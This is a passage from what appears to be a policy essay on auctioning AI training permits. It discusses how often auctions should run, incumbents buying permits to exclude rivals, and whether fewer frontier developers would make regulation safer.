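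Frequent auctions would help newcomers. If the regulator sold three permits every quarter instead of 12 once a year, A would have to outbid C four times a year to keep C out. But a large training run needs all its permits at the same time. If C had bought half of what it needed, A could outbid it for the rest and leave it with too few permits to be useful. Frequent auctions also give companies more chances to see each other's bids and to punish anyone who breaks an agreement to keep prices low. A reasonable compromise would be to sell some permits well in advance and hold a smaller auction every few months.

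### Would fewer developers be safer?

Exclusion harms competition, but some of its effects might help safety. If there were three developers instead of ten, the fee-funded regulator in the earlier example would have more than three times as many examiners per developer. Fewer companies would also have dangerous models that thieves could steal. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer with a comfortable lead has less reason to cut corners on safety.

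But A's largest possible model grows from 6 units to 8 when it buys C's permits. If the most capable model creates most of the new danger, this could easily outweigh the benefit of inspecting one fewer company. The regulator would also depend more on the companies that remain. With only two developers, it could hardly refuse one a license without leaving the other alone at the frontier. It would have fewer safety records to compare, and one company's mistake or abuse of power would matter more.

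Concentration is therefore more attractive if supervisors are strong and the main worry is a reckless race, and less attractive if the main worry is what a dominant company might do. Even a government that wants fewer developers has little reason to let permit buyers decide which ones remain, because a company that buys permits to exclude a rival will remove whichever is cheapest to push out, even if that rival is the most careful developer. Stricter license conditions could also reduce the number of developers, and would at least remove them for failing a safety review.
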